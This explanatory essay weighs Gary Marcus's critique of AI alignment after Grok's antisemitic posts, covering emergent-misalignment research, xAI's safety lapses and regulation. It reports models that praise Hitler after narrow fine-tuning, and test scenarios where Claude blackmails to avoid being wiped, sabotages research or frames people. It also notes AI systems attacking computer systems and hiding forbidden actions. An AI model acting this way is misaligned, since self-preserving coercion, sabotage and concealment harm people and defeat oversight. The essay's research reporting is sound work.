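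A model can behave well most of the time even if the methods used to align it are not good enough for more powerful systems. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic called most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), but said he was very worried about future ones. Grok's behaviour in July is poor evidence against his view of current models, because Grok was unusual. Marcus's case against the methods needs evidence from models whose developers tried harder to align them.

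### Narrow training, broad effects

Some of the best evidence for Marcus's view comes from research on emergent misalignment, which Mowshowitz had mentioned as a possible cause of the July posts. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident and described it in February 2025. They fine-tuned language models on thousands of examples of insecure code, then asked them eight questions unrelated to code. Tufekci recounts that OpenAI's model began praising Hitler, vowing to enslave humanity and trying to trick users into harming themselves.

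The software engineer Sean Goedecke connects this with Grok by arguing that the personalities of language models are "discovered, not made". Pre-training text contains a vast number of characters. Post-training selects some of them, and the prompt narrows the choice further, but the developer has little control over which traits come together. On this view, a company that looks for a blunt, politically incorrect character may also get traits it did not want.

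Later research has made the effect look less mysterious. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in twelve combinations of model and training data. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training examples. Afterwards, another AI model scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100. The closer a prompt was to the training examples, the higher the evilness score tended to be. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

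The relationship is probably looser for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 and reported the result from each model's best layer. They also found that rewriting bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, reduced the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average across their tests. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise describe the misalignment as broad "yet uneven", and used the model's state before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would later answer badly.

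Emergent misalignment fits poorly with xAI's account of 8 July, because it results from training and xAI's lawyer denied that any fine-tuning was involved. Li and colleagues also made models behave badly by instructing them to play an evil character, and in that case the distance from the training examples made no difference, so a bad prompt and bad training can produce equally nasty answers in different ways.

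The research is more relevant to Musk's plan to retrain Grok on "divisive facts". It shows, for several developers' models, that a limited set of examples can change a model's behaviour on subjects the examples never mention. The effects of repairs can be just as hard to foresee. Li and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the same pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model worse. Marcus's description of training data as "a mess" seems reasonable here, although the data's effects are more predictable than they looked in 2025.

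### Examples and reasons

Kutasov and colleagues tested whether good behaviour can spread in the same way. They placed Claude in invented dilemmas where it could reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, Claude learns that it is about to be wiped and has emails revealing an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

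The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting very similar temptations, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then produced transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to explain its ethical reasoning as well as do the right thing, and the best set reduced the rate to about 3%.

Training on conversations that looked much less like the test was even more efficient. In these, a user describes an ethical dilemma of their own and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (fragments of words) of this material worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like transcripts. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the document in which Anthropic sets out its principles, and when the researchers left out this step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time. Training on test-like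 dilemmas improved Claude's scores on those dilemmas but not in wider audits.

Kutasov and colleagues think Claude misbehaved because its safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. In an unfamiliar situation where it could act on its own, they think, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, perhaps including science fiction about treacherous AIs. Something similar may have happened to Grok, which reportedly behaved normally in private chats on 8 July while posting abuse in public threads.

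These experiments support Marcus's view that a model needs moral principles and not just a stock of correct answers. But Kutasov and colleagues taught the principles to an ordinary language model through training data, the approach he called a mess. Marcus could reply that Claude had only learned to write like someone who reasons about ethics. The experiments do not rule this out, since they measured only what the model did, but the distinction would probably not matter to a person it might otherwise have blackmailed.

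It is less clear how reliable such training is. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs between pre-training and post-training. The choice of documents made no substantial difference to its scores on realistic chat and agent tests. Anthropic had got good results from stories about admirable AIs, but with different models and texts, and Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work.

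Jack Lindsey, a colleague at Anthropic, gave a gloomier assessment in December 2026, seven months after their study. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

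The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues were reporting the methods that had worked best, on older models and a limited set of tests. Neither shows that Marcus's remedy, a system that truly represents moral principles, would do better, and he does not describe how to build one. But developers still cannot predict how widely training examples will affect a model's behavior. Bad examples can affect it much more widely than anyone intended, and good ones may hardly affect it outside the situations they resemble. Anthropic has this problem too, although its chatbot scored by far the highest in the Anti-Defamation League's comparison.

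## How dangerous does Marcus think Musk's control of Grok is?

In May 2025, two months before the MechaHitler posts, Marcus debated the podcaster Liron Shapira about p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. In Doom Debates' *Gary Marcus vs. Liron Shapira* (2025), they argued about whether it is roughly 50% or below 1%, with Marcus on the low side. He expected catastrophes, but thought extinction "vanishingly unlikely" because people are resourceful, genetically diverse and spread across the planet. In July, soon after the posts, he put his p(doom) at "maybe 3%".

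Marcus had always found many extinction scenarios contrived, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a superintelligent AI that is told to make paper clips and turns the whole universe into them. He worried more about people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons at home, but he assumed that others would eventually stop them. In July he decided that he had not allowed for a bad actor as powerful as Musk, though he did not come to see AI itself as more malicious.

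### The eleven conditions

Marcus lists eleven things someone might need to "really screw up the planet" and says Musk has them all. The table groups them and adds Marcus's evidence.

| | Marcus's conditions | His evidence about Musk |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Worldwide reach; influence over information; devoted followers; leverage over governments; "boots on the ground" in much of the world | Very little, since he treats Musk's power as obvious |
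| A widely used, badly controlled AI | A desire for military contracts; an AI with a great deal of power; poor control over it | The Pentagon's use of Grok; Musk's plans for robots; days of abusive output from Grok |
| Recklessness | Impulsiveness; disregard for conventions; malice or reckless indifference | Musk's remark at the launch of Grok 4; xAI's neglect of customary safety checks |

Musk's remark at the launch first frightened Marcus. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that Musk asked on stage whether AI would be good or bad for humanity and answered that it would most likely be good. He then said he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the other possibility, because he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". Marcus recalled that in 2014 Musk had compared building AI to summoning a demon, and wrote that Musk now seemed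 content with a catastrophe as long as he had a front-row seat.

That is a harsh reading. Musk was talking about AI in general, and Hetzner also quotes him calling its progress "in some ways a little terrifying". A fatalist could have said the same thing without being indifferent. xAI's failure to monitor Grok on the night of 7 July is better evidence of recklessness.

Marcus also worried about where Grok would be used next. At the launch, Musk repeated his plan to put it into Optimus, the humanoid robot that his car company Tesla is developing, and to build the robots by the "legion", meaning 5,000 at a time. While Marcus was drafting his essay, the Washington Post reported that the US Defense Department had begun using Grok. He feared that language models might eventually command drones and even nuclear weapons. The department could use Grok without giving it any role in weapons, but the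 news came soon after xAI had failed to keep the chatbot from praising Hitler.

### Does the AI have to be clever?

Marcus gives several reasons to doubt his own scenario. He puts the chance that Musk will have a billion robots this decade at "near zero", and thinks the chance is not much higher for the next decade. He adds that Musk's political capital was shrinking, and that Grok was "hardly smart enough" to plan world domination and a long way from artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that can do everything humans can. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Mocks Elon Musk’s AGI Claim to His Face* that even Musk gave the later Grok 5 only a 10% chance of reaching AGI, though he added "and rising".

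In his list of conditions, Marcus says that the AI must be "massively empowered" but "not necessarily very smart". How much harm a system can do depends partly on what it is connected to and how fast someone can switch it off. On 8 July, Grok gave out advice on breaking into a man's house, which required no plan and no great intelligence. X published its replies automatically, and xAI took sixteen hours to stop them. An equally unreliable system controlling armed drones could kill people before anyone intervened.

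This argument is good for accidents but weaker for extinction, because people tend to notice when a stupid machine does something terrible, and the survivors can fight back. Marcus made much the same point himself in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026). He is "pretty confident" that if misuse of AI led to a disaster on the scale of Covid-19, which killed between 19 and 36 million people by the estimate he cites, at least 85% of the planet would support closing down data centres or even bombing them.

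It is unclear what the 3% measures. The essay begins with literal extinction but ends with a warning about an AI that causes "significant harm to the world". Marcus presumably means extinction or something close to it, because in May he already thought a catastrophe was likely, and 3% would be far too low for catastrophes in general. But nearly everything he describes is a reason to expect a big accident, and he doesn't explain how it would kill everyone. He also doesn't set a time limit, and by his own reckoning a robot army could add very little to the risk over the next decade or so.

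Marcus points out that his figure is low by the industry's standards. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, gives a range of 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, while Amodei's colleague Evan Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% within ten years. Wright's title sums up a common complaint about such numbers. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) likewise suggests that people who find the question too complicated simply make up a number. Marcus's estimate is open to the same criticism, because there is no calculation that gets from the eleven conditions to 3%. The estimate is useful mainly as a sign that he had become more worried, and readers can judge his reasons without it.

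### Back to scepticism

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, drew attention by warning that AI might wipe out humanity within five years. Marcus told readers not to worry about that scenario. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), he argued that even if a superintelligent machine wanted to take over the world, someone would still have to explain how this would kill every human. He had never seen a convincing explanation. A week later he called AI doom "mere speculation" compared with nuclear war, because estimates of nuclear casualties are based on Hiroshima, Nagasaki, weapons tests and the known number of warheads.

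Marcus still feared concentrated power, but now he was writing about OpenAI and Anthropic. He argued that investors give these companies billions more every time people warn that AI will kill everyone. He had made a similar argument before the Grok affair, telling Hendrix in *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (2024) that companies talk about "Terminator-like scenarios" to distract from harms they are already causing and do not know how to fix. The July 2025 essay therefore looks like a departure from his usual position, written in a week when Musk's conduct had alarmed him.

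### Safety tests and the missing report

Marcus was more troubled by xAI's refusal to follow conventions that other developers had adopted than by its incompetence. He endorsed a complaint by Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who disclosed that he worked for a competitor. Before releasing a model, developers usually red-team it, which means that testers try to make it misbehave. They also publish a model card, a report on the model's abilities, tests and risks. Marks mainly argued that a developer should know about bad behaviour before release. Marcus concluded that xAI had either skipped the pre-release checks or done them badly.

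xAI did publish a model card for Grok 4 in August 2025, about six weeks after the launch. This partly answers the complaint about reporting, but people who started using the model in July had to do so without it.

Publishing a model card on time might not have prevented the MechaHitler posts. According to xAI, the posts came from an update to a bot already in use, which a report on a new model would not normally cover. Testing every update is duller than doing a big safety review before a launch, and easier to neglect.

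### The image scandal of January 2026

Grok's next major scandal did far more direct harm. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, describes how users tagged @grok under photographs of real people and told it to undress them or "put her in a bikini". The resulting images appeared publicly on X. Most of the victims were women and girls, and some of the images sexualised children, which is illegal under US and international law.

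Some users seem to have been doing this since June or July 2025, but it became a trend in December. By early January, people were requesting nearly 6,700 such images an hour. By 9 January, xAI had limited image generation to paid subscribers. Common Sense Media said the company was making money from the surge instead of stopping it. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, and some governments banned the service. On 15 January, xAI restricted Grok's ability to edit pictures of real people. Testers at Common Sense Media found they could still produce revealing images fairly easily with a free account.

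X and xAI blamed user requests and "adversarial hacking". Musk had given similar explanations for Grok's behaviour in July and November 2025. Users did ask for the images, but they used an image editor that xAI had built and connected to a social network, and their requests were not subtle.

The scandal fits part of Marcus's argument well. A system with no great intelligence hurt many people because its owner had deployed it widely with weak safeguards. The scandal is a weaker example of a company losing control, because xAI could have switched the feature off much sooner and at first chose to charge for it. Marcus had described this kind of harm more than a year earlier, when he told Hendrix in 2024 that people were using "nudify" software to harass teenage girls and that it was not clear whether the law protected the girls.

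### What should governments do?

In the July essay, Marcus called for "serious regulation", liability, auditing, malpractice standards and international treaties. He quoted Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a professor at MIT, who agreed with Marks but thought the public should not have to trust xAI to comply. Marcus did not go into detail, but an auditor could have checked xAI's diagnosis of the July posts, and a malpractice standard would have given a court something to compare xAI's testing with.

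Liability is the measure Marcus has explained most fully. He compared AI companies to factories that dump chemicals in the water and leave society to clean up, and liability would make them pay for the damage. But he does not think liability is enough. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (2026), he reprints an exchange from his May 2023 Senate testimony, in which Republican senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that litigation can take a decade or more. He also said the law had gaps, especially for mass-produced misinformation. Nobody was sure, for instance, whether chatbots fell under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post.

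These gaps matter for Grok. Will Stancil is at least an identifiable person with a specific complaint, but it is much harder to say who could sue over the antisemitic posts. Marcus prefers the comparison to aviation, which has several layers of regulation as well as liability because lawsuits come only after a crash.

Marcus has little faith in letting companies regulate themselves. In September 2026 he compared it to asking cigarette companies to make their own safety decisions. He complained that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra although it was harder to monitor than its predecessor. He made his case on PBS News on 29 September, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). A few days later, now talking about the whole industry and not just Musk, he warned that AI would cost lives and that the White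 House's safety frameworks were insufficient (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*).

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety information when they release a new one, much as Marks wanted, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. But the law is about extreme dangers, and defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Grok's posts of July 2025 were vile but fell far short of that threshold, so xAI would probably not have had to report them. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Audits are one of Marcus's remedies, but an auditor looking for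 catastrophic risks may have no reason to check a chatbot for hate speech.

Marcus wants federal rules and supports a framework from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal. But Hawley himself said in 2023 that regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they are supposed to watch. This objection applies especially to Musk, whose leverage over governments is one reason Marcus thinks he is dangerous. A regulator could be weakest against the person who worries Marcus most. That is a reason to combine regulation with liability and treaties, as Marcus proposes, since even Musk would find it hard to influence regulators, courts and foreign governments all at once.
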